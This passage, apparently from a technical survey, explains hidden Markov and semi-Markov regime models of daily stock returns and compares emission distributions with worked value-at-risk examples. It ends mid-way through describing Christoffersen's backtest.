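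Extra regimes slow the decay only if their transition probabilities differ. In the three-regime matrix that reproduced heavy-tailed turbulent days, an "extreme" day and an ordinary turbulent day had the same probabilities for the next day's regime. The matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.95 and 0, so the third regime fattens the tail but does not lengthen the memory. In Alswaidan and colleagues' formulation, the number of terms in the decay is at most the rank of the transition matrix after subtracting the long-run shares. *Hierarchical Markov Normal Mixture Models with Applications to Financial Asset Returns* (2024) derives restrictions of the same kind for every whole-number power of the returns.

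A second exponential term can greatly improve the fit. The sum 0.27 × 0.95^h + 0.17 × 0.998^h matches the S&P 500 correlations of 0.33 at ten days and 0.14 at 100 days. At 250 days it gives 0.10, the same as a power law through those two points. The two curves differ noticeably only at gaps of several years. At 1,000 days, the sum gives 0.02 and the power law gives 0.06. But an eigenvalue of 0.998 describes changes that take about 500 trading days to fade, and ten years of data contain few such changes.

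Another obstacle is that the number of transition probabilities grows with the square of the number of regimes. *Stylised facts of financial time series and hidden Markov models*, by Nystrup, Madsen and Lindström, uses a continuous-time model, in which the number of parameters grows only linearly. For example, if the chain can jump only between neighbouring regimes, K regimes need 2(K − 1) switching rates instead of K(K − 1) probabilities. A continuous-time model with four regimes described daily returns better than a discrete-time model with three, with about the same number of parameters.

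### What Rydén, Teräsvirta and Åsbrink found

*Stylized facts of daily return series and the hidden Markov model* (Rydén, Teräsvirta and Åsbrink, 1998) is the best-known test of hidden Markov models (HMMs) on daily returns. Clive Granger and Zhuanxin Ding had listed regularities in long return series and suggested that returns follow a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. The 1998 paper showed that a mixture of zero-mean normal distributions has most of the same properties, and that a hidden Markov chain can produce the dependence over time. The HMMs were fitted to ten subseries taken from a series of about 17,000 daily S&P 500 returns.

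Rydén and colleagues found that the models reproduced the listed regularities "quite well", with one exception. According to *Long Memory of Financial Time Series and Hidden Markov Models* (Nystrup, Madsen and Lindström, 2017), this was the slow decay of the correlations between absolute or squared returns, which Rydén and colleagues considered the hardest fact to reproduce. Later papers tend to mention only this exception. Alswaidan and colleagues call it a negative result that shaped two decades of work.

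Rydén and colleagues also reported that the parameter estimates sometimes varied considerably from one subseries to the next. This finding has received less attention but may matter more to a risk manager, who estimates a model on one stretch of data and uses it on the next. Some of the variation must be sampling error, because each subseries had 1,700 days, in which the two-regime example would enter the turbulent regime only about 14 times. According to Bulla's *Application of Hidden Markov Models and Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2006), the three-regime estimates also depended heavily on outliers.

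But if the parameters did change, the two findings are connected. Drift in the level of volatility also makes the correlations fade slowly, and a model with fixed parameters can't represent that drift.

### The cost in a ten-day forecast

Suppose an analyst gets everything in the two-regime example right except the staying probability of the turbulent regime, setting it at 0.90 instead of 0.96. Turbulent spells then appear to last 10 days on average instead of 25. The exact ten-day calculation gives the following forecasts.

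| Forecast for the next ten days | Staying probability 0.96 (true) | Staying probability 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| **Market turbulent today** | | |
| Expected turbulent days | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| Standard deviation | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| VaR at 1% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| **Market calm today** | | |
| Expected turbulent days | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 2.56% | 2.51% |
| VaR at 1% | 6.3% | 6.1% |

If the ten-day period starts in turbulence, losses would exceed the analyst's VaR 1.6% of the time instead of 1%. The error has little effect on forecasts made in calm markets, because the length of turbulence matters only if turbulence begins within the ten days, which it usually doesn't. Since the market is calm 80% of the time, a backtest that pools all days would mostly test forecasts that the error barely affects.

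In a long sample, sampling error alone is unlikely to produce an error this large. Ten years of data contain about 500 turbulent days. If the regimes were visible, the standard error of the staying probability would be 0.009, and 0.90 would be seven standard errors from the truth. The error could come from isolated large returns that the model mistakes for brief turbulent regimes. It could also come from a short estimation window. With 250 days, 50 of them turbulent, the standard error rises to 0.028, and an estimate near 0.90 is only about two standard errors from the truth.

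A model can also match the average length of regimes but get the distribution of lengths wrong. Suppose three quarters of turbulent spells are of a short kind averaging 10 days and the rest are of a long kind averaging 70, with the same spread of returns in both. The overall average is still 25 days, turbulence still takes up a fifth of all days, and the long-run distribution of returns does not change. The correlation between absolute returns on adjacent days also stays at 0.27, but at a lag of a hundred days it is 0.03 instead of 0.002.

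An analyst may know that the market is turbulent but model all turbulent spells as one regime with geometrically distributed durations and the correct mean. The analyst's forecast of how much longer the spell will last is then the same every day, although the correct forecast depends on how long it has already lasted.

| | Single geometric regime, any day | Two kinds of spell, first day | Two kinds of spell, fortieth day |
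|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving tomorrow | 4% | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| Standard deviation over 10 days | 5.8% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| Standard deviation over 60 days | 11.1% | 10.2% | 13.0% |

A turbulent spell that has lasted forty trading days is almost certainly one of the long ones. Over a ten-day horizon, the error is modest in either direction. Over a sixty-day horizon, the analyst understates the standard deviation by 15% when the market has already been turbulent for two months.

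### Semi-Markov models

A hidden semi-Markov model (HSMM) gives each regime its own distribution of sojourn times, which are the lengths of visits to that regime. When a visit ends, the chain must move to a different regime, so the diagonal of the transition matrix is zero, as *Statistical identification with hidden Markov models of large order splitting strategies* (2010) explains. Speech researchers introduced these models in 1980 because hidden Markov models (HMMs) described the length of sounds badly.

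Bulla applied them to daily returns on 18 European sector indices from 1987 to 2005, most with 4,824 observations, in joint work with Ingo Bulla that also appeared as a paper in 2006. The ideal would be to estimate the probability of each length separately and see what shape emerges. Bulla tried this and found the estimates too unstable to use. The sample of sojourn times is small even when the sample of returns is large, since a spell of 25 days supplies 25 returns and only one length. Bulla settled for the negative binomial distribution,

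P(D = d) = Γ(d − 1 + r) / [Γ(r) (d − 1)!] × q^r (1 − q)^(d−1),

where Γ is the gamma function. It has one more parameter than the geometric distribution and reduces to it when r = 1. If r is below one, the chance of leaving falls the longer the visit lasts. If r is above one, the chance rises.

With two regimes and normal emissions, the two extra parameters raised the log-likelihood by 36 points on average, a statistically significant improvement in every sector. The mean squared error in the autocorrelations of squared returns, at lags of up to 100 days, fell by about 40%. The estimate of r was at most 0.23, far below one, in both regimes of all 18 sectors.

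Those estimates imply some odd regimes. In the Industrials sector, the HMM's volatile regime lasted 40 days on average. The HSMM's average is 7 days, but very few visits last about that long, since 72% last a single day and a visit that has already lasted three months has only about a 2% chance of ending the next day. Many of the one-day visits are probably large returns in a quiet market that are too extreme for the calm regime's normal distribution. The average visit became longer when Bulla switched to Student's t emissions, which have heavier tails, but the HSMM's overall error in the autocorrelations was then no smaller than the HMM's, because the fit at short gaps got worse. None of the models fitted the autocorrelations well for banks, insurers and financial services, and Bulla had no explanation.

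Alswaidan and colleagues dispute how much of the error comes from the geometric sojourn time. They compared HMMs with different emission distributions and numbers of regimes on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and on a panel of 30 shares. Once a model had a few regimes, the number of geometric terms no longer seemed to limit the fit for the typical share, and more flexible emission distributions reduced the remaining misfit more than additional terms did.

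This is compatible with Bulla's result. Bulla's HMM had only two regimes, so its autocorrelations decayed at a single rate, and a better sojourn distribution helps most in that case. Alswaidan and colleagues also measured fit differently, counting the distribution of returns as well as their autocorrelations. They do not claim that a few terms can imitate long memory in general, and their HSMM benchmark matched or beat their main model on fit within a single window.

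One drawback of a hidden semi-Markov model (HSMM) is that it takes more computation than a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM filter updates one probability per regime each day. An HSMM filter also tracks how long the current regime has lasted, so it needs a probability for each combination of regime and duration, or 500 for two regimes that can each last up to 250 days. This lets the forecast on the first day of a turbulent regime differ from the forecast on the fortieth.

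The extra flexibility of a semi-Markov model is not always worth having. *Statistical identification with hidden Markov models of large order splitting strategies* compares hidden Markov and hidden semi-Markov models on 28 series that record whether market participants were adding to or reducing their holdings, and chooses the HMM. *A semi-Markov model for price returns* (2011) applies the semi-Markov idea to the returns themselves instead of to a hidden regime. Its model produced autocorrelations of squared returns much closer to those of actual share prices than a Markov chain did, but they were still far too low.

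### Transition probabilities that respond to data

Another way to escape a constant chance of leaving is to let it depend on something observable. Diebold, Lee and Weinbach proposed this in 1994, and Filardo applied it to business cycles in the same year. In the version that Modée, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-regime Markov-switching models with time-varying transition probabilities*, use, the probability of moving from regime i to regime j on day t is

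1 / (1 + exp(−(ωᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ xₜ₋₁))),

where x is the driving variable and Aᵢⱼ measures its influence. Take a calm regime with a 1% chance of turning turbulent when x is at its average, and let A be 1 for each standard deviation of x. When x is two standard deviations above average, the chance is 6.9%. The driver can be the previous observation, an outside variable or a measure of how much the last observation would have changed the likelihood, known as the score.

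The new coefficients are hard to estimate. Modée and colleagues simulated data from models with two and three regimes, using 50 series for each setting. With three regimes driven by the previous observation, the true coefficients were no larger than 0.05 in size, but the typical estimation error with 1,000 observations was 0.55. The 95% confidence intervals for the baseline transition probabilities contained the true values only 75% of the time. When the score was the driver, its estimated coefficient was about zero whatever the true value, because small changes in the regimes' variances could offset it.

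They also fitted models with the wrong driver, or none. This made little difference to forecasts of the next observation, and in nearly every setting the models' average squared forecast errors agreed to within 1%. The largest gap was 1.6%, and there the correct model did worst, presumably because its coefficients had to be estimated. These are forecasts of the mean, which depends mostly on the average level of each regime. Forecasts of volatility, or of a rare loss over ten days, may not be equally robust.

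Modée and colleagues conclude that the choice of what drives the transition probabilities affects the inferred regimes. Their simulations measure the accuracy of the regime probabilities only for correctly specified models, so they do not show how much a wrong driver would change those probabilities. Their application to monthly changes in US Treasury yields from 1961 to 2024 provides better evidence. They fitted three regimes to each of four maturities, and the table gives each driver's rise in log-likelihood over a model with constant transition probabilities. Each driver adds six parameters, so the rise must exceed 6 to improve the AIC and about 19.5 to improve the BIC.

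| Maturity | Driven by last month's change in yield | Driven by last month's level of yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6 | 21.4 |
| 12 months | 2.5 | 24.6 |
| 36 months | 0.7 | 11.8 |
| 72 months | 0.4 | 10.1 |

The level of the yield carries information about the regime, but its latest change does not. Making the transitions depend on the level also changes the regimes, even with the same data and number of regimes. The monthly standard deviation in the calmest regime doubles for one-month yields, from 0.026 to 0.053 percentage points, and nearly halves for one-year yields, from 0.104 to 0.056.

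The regimes match well-known episodes, such as the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation in the early 1980s and a single very volatile month, March 2020. Modée and colleagues rightly give this little weight, since any model of volatility regimes would pick out the same periods. Their comparison also relies only on the data used for fitting.

Outside drivers also make it harder to forecast risk more than a day ahead. Tomorrow's transition probabilities depend on today's value of x, which is known, but those for the rest of a ten-day period depend on future values of x. The forecaster therefore needs a second model to predict x, which adds its own errors.

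### Parameters that drift

Nystrup and colleagues fitted a model with two regimes and normal emissions to S&P 500 returns from 1928 to 2014, letting the parameters change over time to account for the instability that Rydén and colleagues had reported. The model reproduced the long memory of squared returns, which suggests that much of the slow decay in their autocorrelation comes from parameter drift over the decades rather than from the shape of the sojourn distribution. It also improved one-day-ahead density forecasts. Forecasting the drift, instead of assuming that the latest parameters would persist, improved them further.

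One common way to estimate drifting parameters is to give old observations less weight, for example by multiplying each day's term in the log-likelihood by a factor f < 1 for every day that has passed since. The weights then sum to at most 1/(1 − f), so f = 0.996 is equivalent to keeping about 250 days. A smaller f lets the estimates adapt faster but leaves less data to estimate from. The two-regime example has about two turbulent spells in 250 days, too few to estimate well how long such spells last. After 500 calm days in a row, the data from the last turbulent spell carry less than 14% of their original weight, so the estimate of how bad turbulence can be depends on very little data when the next spell may be about to start.

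### Jump models

A jump model starts from a different complaint, that fitted regimes switch too often. It assigns every day to exactly one regime and chooses the regimes s₁, …, sₙ and their parameters θ to minimise

Σₜ ℓ(rₜ, θ(sₜ)) + λ × (number of switches),

where ℓ measures how badly a return fits its regime and λ is now a penalty that the analyst sets. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the best parameters for the current assignment of days, and then the best assignment for those parameters.

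In the two-regime example, the most probable sequence of regimes under the HMM marks an isolated return in a calm market as a turbulent day if it exceeds 3.1% in either direction. If ℓ is the negative log density and each switch has a penalty of 10, the threshold rises to 4.8%, so fewer isolated returns produce a regime of their own.

The jump model also takes longer to detect real turbulence. Assigning a typical turbulent day to the right regime improves the fit by about 2.5 points, so the jump model needs about four such days before the better fit outweighs the penalty for switching, compared with two for the HMM. It needs about 16 typical calm days to recognise that turbulence has ended, because each calm day is only weak evidence of a change.

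The penalty is a tuning parameter, not an estimate, so it should not be used in a VaR formula. A penalty of 10 per switch, for example, corresponds to a daily switching probability of 0.0045%, which would make the average regime last 87 years. To forecast ten days ahead, the analyst has to count how often the market switched between the regimes assigned to past days and build a transition matrix from those frequencies. Using that matrix again assumes that regime durations follow a geometric distribution.

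## Errors from the assumed shape of returns within a regime

Fitted regimes can also switch too often when the emission distribution makes large returns too rare. In the two-regime example, the calm regime produces a daily fall of more than 3% about once in 110,000 days. If such falls are more common than that in calm markets, the filter can account for them only as a change of regime.

### How one large return becomes a change of regime

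The usual heavy-tailed alternative to the normal is Student's t distribution, whose density is

f(r) = (c/s) × [1 + (r − μ)²/(νs²)]^(−(ν+1)/2),

where μ is the centre, s is a scale and c makes the total probability one. The degrees of freedom, ν, control the tails. Far out, the probability of a loss above x falls in proportion to x^(−ν), so a small ν means heavy tails, while a large ν gives something close to a normal distribution. The standard deviation is s√(ν/(ν − 2)), which is finite only if ν is above 2, and the kurtosis is finite only if ν is above 4. Since the S&P 500's daily losses thin out with a power between −2.7 and −2.9, a ν of 4 is a moderate choice.

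Suppose both regimes have t emissions with 4 degrees of freedom, with the same standard deviations and staying probabilities as before. The index again falls 3% after an evening when the filtered probability of turbulence was 1%.

| | Normal emissions | t emissions, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Density at −3%, calm | 0.0000585 | 0.00229 |
| Density at −3%, turbulent | 0.0648 | 0.0403 |
| Ratio, turbulent to calm | about 1,100 | 17.6 |
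| **Filtered probability of turbulence** | **96%** | **26%** |
| One-day VaR at 1%, evening before | 1.74% | 1.99% |
| One-day VaR at 1%, evening after | 4.59% | 3.44% |

The normal and t distributions have similar densities in the turbulent regime. Nearly all the difference between the two probabilities comes from the calm regime, where the t distribution makes a 3% fall about 40 times more likely than the normal does. The correct probability is 96% if the market's returns within each regime are normal and 26% if they follow the t distribution.

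Suppose returns within each regime follow the t distribution but the analyst assumes they are normal. If the analyst's filtered probability of turbulence is 1%, a daily move of more than 2.4% in either direction raises it above one half. Such a move would occur on about one calm day in 1,300 if returns were normal, but with t returns it occurs on one in 112. Turbulence begins after one calm day in 100, so false alarms are nearly as common as real changes.

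The false alarms also lower the estimated persistence. In the most probable sequence of regimes given the full series of returns, an isolated move is classed as turbulent only if it exceeds 3.1%. With t-distributed returns, this happens on about one calm day in 300. If each of these days counts as a one-day visit to turbulence, calm spells appear to average about 75 days instead of 100, and turbulent ones about 19 instead of 25. These averages are rough because an actual fit would also adjust the standard deviations.

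Bates (2008), in *Stock Market Crash Risk, 1926–2006*, points out that whether a return counts as an outlier depends on that day's estimate of volatility, which an outlier such as the 1987 crash can itself distort. No choice of distribution removes this circularity.

### The tail that normal emissions leave out

One might expect the heavier tails to raise the long-run VaR considerably. At the 1% level they don't.

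| Long run | Normal emissions | t emissions, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 1% | 3.29% | 3.18% |
| ES at 1% | 4.13% | 4.68% |
| VaR at 0.1% | 5.15% | 6.65% |
| Loss above 10% | once in about 69,000 years | once in about 18 years |

With the same standard deviation, a t distribution has more returns near zero and more very large gains and losses than a normal distribution, and fewer returns in between. The 1% VaR lies near the point where the two tails cross, so a backtest at that level can barely show which distribution is right. Assuming the wrong one misstates the size of losses beyond the VaR.

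The model with t emissions also comes much closer to the index, where losses above a given threshold become about 7 times rarer each time the threshold doubles. In the model, they become 8 times rarer from 3% to 6% and 13 times rarer from 6% to 12%.

Wrongly assuming that returns within each regime are normally distributed understates risk on most days and overstates it straight after an isolated shock. On a quiet evening, the analyst who makes this assumption sets the VaR at 1.74%, and losses exceed it on 1.5% of such days instead of 1%. On the evening after the fall, the same analyst's VaR is a third too high.

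### Other distributions and how to fit them

An analyst who maximises the likelihood directly can change the emission family by replacing only the density function. An analyst who uses EM must also change the update step for the emission parameters.

For t emissions, the updates rest on the fact that a t variable is a normal variable whose variance is itself random. Alswaidan and colleagues give each return a weight that estimates the inverse of this hidden variance (measured in units of sⱼ²),

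uₜ(j) = (νⱼ + 1) / [νⱼ + ((rₜ − μⱼ)/sⱼ)²],

and then use it alongside the smoothed probabilities gₜ(j):

μⱼ ← Σ gₜ(j) uₜ(j) rₜ / Σ gₜ(j) uₜ(j),

sⱼ² ← Σ gₜ(j) uₜ(j) (rₜ − μⱼ)² / Σ gₜ(j).

A large return suggests a high variance, so it gets a low weight. In the calm regime with 4 degrees of freedom, a return of zero has a weight of 1.25 and a 3% fall has a weight of 0.12. A return's weighted square always stays below (ν + 1)s², which limits how much one crash can inflate the calm regime's scale, whereas normal emissions set no such limit.

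No formula gives the degrees of freedom, ν, so Alswaidan and colleagues search for the best value between 2.1 and 50 in every fitting cycle. Allain and Kogelbauer, who work with twelve monthly indicators, fix ν at 6 and also cut off standardised values beyond ±4. Fixing ν is less flexible, but a regime with few observations provides little information for estimating its tail.

The Laplace distribution, with density exp(−|r − μ|/b)/(2b), has a sharp peak and tails that fall exponentially. Its updates are simple: μ becomes a weighted median of the returns and b their weighted average distance from it. The generalised error distribution, which some writers call the generalised normal, has a density proportional to

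exp[−(|r − μ|/α)^p].

The distribution is normal when p is 2 and Laplace when p is 1, so one can choose between them by estimating p from the data. The scale α can be calculated with a formula, but μ and p require a numerical search. *Modelling Financial Returns with Mixtures of Generalized Normal Distributions* (Duttilo, 2024) fits two-regime models of this kind to the Euro Stoxx 50 index. Some versions share parameters between the regimes.

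All of these distributions are symmetric, so within a regime large gains are as likely as large losses. A skewed t distribution adds a parameter that makes one tail heavier. Volatility also tends to rise after falls, which Alswaidan and colleagues give as another reason to want skewness because they say symmetric emissions cannot produce this pattern. Symmetric emissions can produce it if the regimes have different means, but the effect is very small in the two-regime example. With a mean of +0.05% in the calm regime and −0.10% in the turbulent one, the correlation between today's return and the size of tomorrow's is about −0.03.

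Ammann, Adam and Koslik (2026), in *Non-Homogeneous Markov-Switching Generalized Additive Models for Location, Scale, and Shape*, go furthest by letting the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of each regime vary smoothly with outside variables. They penalize roughness in the fitted curves. Their share example models Lufthansa's closing price rather than its return, so its regimes don't translate directly into a VaR.

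### When heavy tails hide a crisis

With heavy-tailed emissions, a large return is weaker evidence of turbulence, which reduces false alarms but also delays the recognition of a real crisis. The table gives the filtered probability of turbulence after one fall, again starting from 1%.

| Size of the fall | Normal | Laplace | t, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 96% | 26% | 26% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 83% | 42% |
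| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 53% |

The Laplace and t distributions give similar probabilities of the high-volatility regime after a 3% fall, but very different ones after a 10% fall. When both regimes have the same ν, the ratio of the two t densities can never exceed the ratio of the standard deviations raised to the power ν, which here is (2.0/0.7)⁴, or about 67. Under the t distribution, a single day's return, even a fall of 30%, therefore cannot raise the probability above 57%. But two 3% falls in a row raise it to 86% under either distribution.

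If returns within each regime are normal, the t filter is slow to detect turbulence. A turbulent day adds an average of 2.5 points to the log odds of turbulence with normal densities, but only 1.1 with t densities. Overcoming initial odds of 50 to 1 against turbulence takes 3.9 points, or about two typical turbulent days with normal densities and four with t densities. On the evening after the 3% fall, the t model's VaR of 3.44% would be too low, and losses would exceed it 3.9% of the time instead of 1%. An analyst who is unsure about the tails therefore risks an error on quiet evenings by using normal densities, or a larger error on rarer, worse evenings by using t densities.

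Giving heavy tails to the calm regime alone is worse, because an extreme return can then count as evidence of calm. Far enough into the tails, the regime with the fewest degrees of freedom (ν) has the highest density, however small its scale. With t emissions in the calm regime and normal emissions in the turbulent one, a 10% fall lowers the probability of turbulence from 2% before the return is known to 0.2% after. Fitting could produce this combination if the calm regime had absorbed a few isolated crashes. Forcing all regimes to share one ν prevents this error when their means are equal.

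In *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026) study the same trade-off in a model that can add new regimes as data arrives. They prove that giving outliers less weight when updating a regime's parameters isn't enough. Because a new regime starts with wide uncertainty, an extreme observation still fits it better than any existing regime, so the model creates one. They address this by choosing the regime from short batches of observations instead of single ones. With larger batches, the model resists more outliers but takes longer to detect a real change. The method cut one-step forecast errors by up to 67% against competing online methods on order-book data, electricity demand and simulated series, but those errors don't measure how well it estimates the probability of a large loss.

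### How much the choice changes the fitted regimes

Bulla (2010), in *Hidden Markov models with t components*, compared t and normal emissions on daily returns. The t emissions reproduced several stylised facts better, made the fit more robust to outliers and significantly increased the persistence of the regimes. Bulla also allowed different types of distribution in different regimes. *Interconnected risk contributions* (2014) also reports that t emissions led to longer and more stable periods of volatility in US financial sectors.

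These results match the mechanism, but longer regimes do not prove that a model is better. Heavier tails tend to lengthen fitted regimes even when the market really does have short bursts of turbulence, because the model can assign those bursts to the calm regime. Simulations are more informative because the true regimes are known.

Adam, Langrock and Weiß (2019), in *Penalized estimation of flexible hidden Markov models for time series of counts*, simulated 200 series of 500 counts from two regimes, each with a 95% chance of continuing from one count to the next. One regime had a narrower distribution than the Poisson, the standard choice for counts, and the other had a wide distribution with two peaks. They fitted three models: the correct one, one that assumed a Poisson distribution in each regime, and one that estimated the shape of each distribution from the data with a penalty on roughness.

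| Fitted emissions | Average error, leaving regime 1 | Average error, leaving regime 2 | Observations in the wrong regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct family | 0.012 | 0.013 | 3.3% |
| Poisson | 0.122 | 0.395 | 24.0% |
| Estimated shape, with penalty | 0.012 | 0.014 | 4.1% |

The true probability of leaving is 0.05, so an average error of 0.395 must come mostly from estimates that are far too high. A regime that lasts 20 steps on average would appear to last two or three. Yet a mixture of two Poisson distributions described the pooled counts fairly well, so the analyst would not have seen the problem in a plot of all the data. The effect won't be the same size for share returns. Adam and colleagues deliberately chose a difficult case, and most of the misclassified observations came from the lower of the two peaks. Returns within a regime are unlikely to have a second peak like this.

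Skewed returns can also make regimes harder to identify. *Expectile hidden Markov regression models for analyzing cryptocurrency returns* (2023) simulates three-regime data with normal and skewed t errors. Its method fits expectiles, which resemble quantiles but depend on squared distances. When the errors were skewed, the method recovered the true regimes less well in the right tail. In the middle of the distribution, the ICL criterion usually chose two regimes instead of three.

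In theory, the shape of returns within each regime can be estimated from the data instead of assumed. Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, proved that the distribution of the observations determines the number of regimes, the transition matrix and every emission distribution, whatever their shapes. This holds if no two regimes have the same emission distribution and the transition matrix has full rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. If the number of regimes K is known, the joint distribution of 2K + 1 consecutive returns is enough (five daily returns for two regimes).

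The rank condition explains when a heavy tail and an extra regime are indistinguishable. In the earlier example with extreme turbulent days, two rows of the transition matrix are identical, so the condition fails, and no amount of data could separate "a third regime" from "turbulence with a heavy tail". A two-regime matrix fails only if its two rows are equal, meaning that today's regime does not help predict tomorrow's. Persistence therefore makes it possible to separate a change of regime from an unusual return.

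For rare losses, though, some assumption about shape is unavoidable. Adam and colleagues fitted a model without a penalty to 107 years of major earthquake counts, and it gave zero probability to a year with 33 earthquakes only because no such year had occurred. Forecasting the 0.1% VaR from ten years of daily returns presents the same problem, since the data should contain only two or three losses that large.

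### Four emission families on the S&P 500

The most detailed recent comparison is by Alswaidan and colleagues. They fitted HMMs that differed only in their emission distribution (normal, t, Laplace or generalised error) to 2,516 daily returns of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, from January 2014 to January 2024, and kept the 572 days up to 20 April 2026 for testing. They chose three regimes because tests on held-out data showed no clear difference between three regimes and six, and three also had the best BIC.

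They simulated 1,000 series from each model and compared them with the real one. The pass rate in the table is the share of simulated series whose pooled returns did not differ significantly from the actual returns in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The last column is the average error in the autocorrelations of absolute returns at lags of up to a year.

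| Model | Kurtosis, fitting period | Kurtosis, test period | Pass rate, fitting period | Pass rate, test period | Autocorrelation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual returns | 10.7 | 8.3 | – | – | – |
| Normal | 6.8 | 6.6 | 91.5% | 78.0% | 0.046 |
| t, one ν for all regimes | 7.7 | 7.5 | 91.9% | 82.1% | 0.053 |
| t, separate ν with a penalty | 21.9 | 13.6 | 91.9% | 81.4% | 0.053 |
| Laplace | 8.2 | 8.2 | 80.5% | 63.6% | 0.053 |
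| Generalised error | 8.5 | 8.1 | 90.3% | 78.4% | 0.053 |
| Semi-Markov, normal | 6.5 | 6.4 | 98.4% | 91.0% | 0.063 |
| Random draws from past returns | 10.6 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 91.8% | 0.063 |

The t model with a common ν, which Alswaidan and colleagues recommend, closed about a fifth of the gap in kurtosis in the fitting period and half of it in the test period. This is weaker than their claim that a heavy-tailed emission closed most of the gap. The Laplace and generalised error models came closer to the actual kurtosis, but the Laplace fitted the rest of the distribution worst. The t model with a separate ν in each regime gave far too high a kurtosis, partly because its penalty had been tuned for 18 regimes and partly because a regime with ν near 2 has no finite kurtosis. The actual kurtosis in the fitting period is also so uncertain that its 95% interval includes even the normal model's 6.8.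 A score for the whole forecast distribution did not separate the four families either.

Two simpler or older methods, random draws from past returns and a semi-Markov model with normal emissions, had higher pass rates than all of them. But the pass rate ignores the order of the days. Random draws have no volatility clustering by construction, and the semi-Markov model's autocorrelation error was just as large as that of the random draws. This is surprising for a model designed to describe how long regimes last, and it suggests that its fitted regimes mainly shaped the pooled distribution.

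Heavy tails also raised the autocorrelation error here, from 0.046 to 0.053, about 40% of the way to the error expected with no clustering. Switching to t emissions with 4 degrees of freedom also weakens clustering in the two-regime example. The correlation between absolute returns on adjacent days falls from 0.27 to 0.18 because there is more noise within each regime.

With 18 regimes, heavy tails became mostly unnecessary. In the t model, 13 regimes reached the upper limit of ν = 50, which is practically normal, and only two had ν close to 2, which gives very heavy tails. In the generalised error model, four regimes, mostly volatile ones, had roughly Laplace tails, while 11 had thinner tails than a normal distribution. When there are many regimes, each describes a narrow slice of returns, so adding regimes has much the same effect as using heavy-tailed distributions.

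For the VaR test, Alswaidan and colleagues kept the parameters fixed and updated only the regime probabilities each day. They compared the HMMs with two methods without regimes. A filtered bootstrap rescales past returns to current volatility, and CAViaR models the VaR directly from its past values.

| Model | Exceptions at 5% (28.6 expected) | Exceptions at 1% (5.7 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 3 regimes | 35 | 9 |
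| Normal, 18 regimes | 26 | 9 |
| t with penalty, 3 regimes | 32 | 8 |
| t with penalty, 18 regimes | 29 | 10 |
| Filtered bootstrap | 24 | 8 |
| CAViaR | 25 | 6 |

All six passed a test of whether exceptions had the right frequency and did not follow one another. A stricter test checks whether past information could have predicted the exceptions. At the 1% VaR level, it rejected the filtered bootstrap, CAViaR and the normal model with 18 regimes, but not the normal model with three. Alswaidan and colleagues see this as an advantage for the three-regime model, but the margin is narrow, with p-values of 0.06 for that model and 0.04 for the bootstrap. They report no result of this test for the t models.

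These results give no reason to prefer heavy-tailed emissions for a 1% VaR. With three regimes, the median VaR forecast was 2.2% under the t model and 1.8% under the normal model, and the t model had one fewer exception in 572 days. A difference between the models would be easier to find in expected shortfall or in VaR at the 0.1% level, but testing either takes far more data.

The worst failures had little to do with the emission family. Alswaidan and colleagues refitted the three-regime model on six successive windows and tested each fit on the period that followed. The pass rate had a median of 62% but was below 10% in the two windows that contained the COVID crash of 2020 and the start of the 2022 rate rises. Every method in the comparison failed in those two windows. The VaR forecasts passed 19 of 24 backtests across the six windows, and the failures were concentrated in the same two.

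The t model also performed poorly on individual shares. Its median pass rate in the test period was 69% across a panel of 30, and the worst results were for companies such as Eli Lilly and UnitedHealth, whose returns moved outside the range seen during fitting. Refitting every quarter raised the median to 85% but did not improve the result for a gold fund. A model can also fail when the market becomes calmer. One fitted to returns from the volatile decade of 1994 to 2004 had a pass rate of only 3% to 5% on the calm market of 2004 to 2006.

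## How well regime models forecast risk out of sample

A model that fits past returns well may still forecast the next loss badly. Backtests check this by comparing each day's VaR or ES forecast with the loss that followed. Published backtests of regime models disagree, partly because large losses are too rare to test the forecasts conclusively.

### How little an exception count can show

The simplest backtest counts exceptions. If the VaR is correct and exceptions are independent, each of n days has the same probability p of an exception. Kupiec's test takes the x exceptions that occurred and compares their likelihood at the observed rate, x/n, with their likelihood at p:

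LR = 2 ln[(1 − x/n)^(n−x) (x/n)^x] − 2 ln[(1 − p)^(n−x) p^x].

The test rejects the model at the 5% level when LR is above 3.84. For a 1% VaR over 250 days, the model passes if losses exceed the VaR on one to six days.

Bank regulators use a simpler rule, the Basel Framework's traffic-light scheme, which puts a model in the green zone if it has four or fewer exceptions in 250 days, the yellow zone if it has five to nine, and the red zone if it has ten or more. The table shows how likely a 1% VaR model is to pass, given how often losses actually exceed its forecasts.

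| True exception rate | Green zone, 250 days | Passes Kupiec's test, 250 days | Passes Kupiec's test, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89% | 91% | 96% |
| 1.5% | 68% | 89% | 48% |
| 2% | 44% | 76% | 4% |
| 3% | 13% | 37% | under 0.1% |

A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have still has a 44% chance of a green rating. A stricter threshold would flag more bad models but also more correct ones, 11% of which already fall outside the green zone.

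The 1.5% row matches the exception rate on quiet days when an analyst assumes normal emissions but the true emissions follow a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. Even with eight years of such days, a backtest would fail to detect the error about half the time.

### Exceptions that cluster

A VaR can have the right number of exceptions at the wrong times. In the two-regime example, losses exceed a constant VaR of 3.29%, the long-run 1% VaR, on 1% of all days but on 5% of turbulent days, which account for practically all the exceptions.

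Christoffersen's test looks for this by comparing days that follow an exception with days that don't. Let q₁ and q₀ be the exception rates on these two kinds of day and q the overall rate. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of days of type j that follow a day of type i, where 1 means an exception and 0 means none. The statistic is

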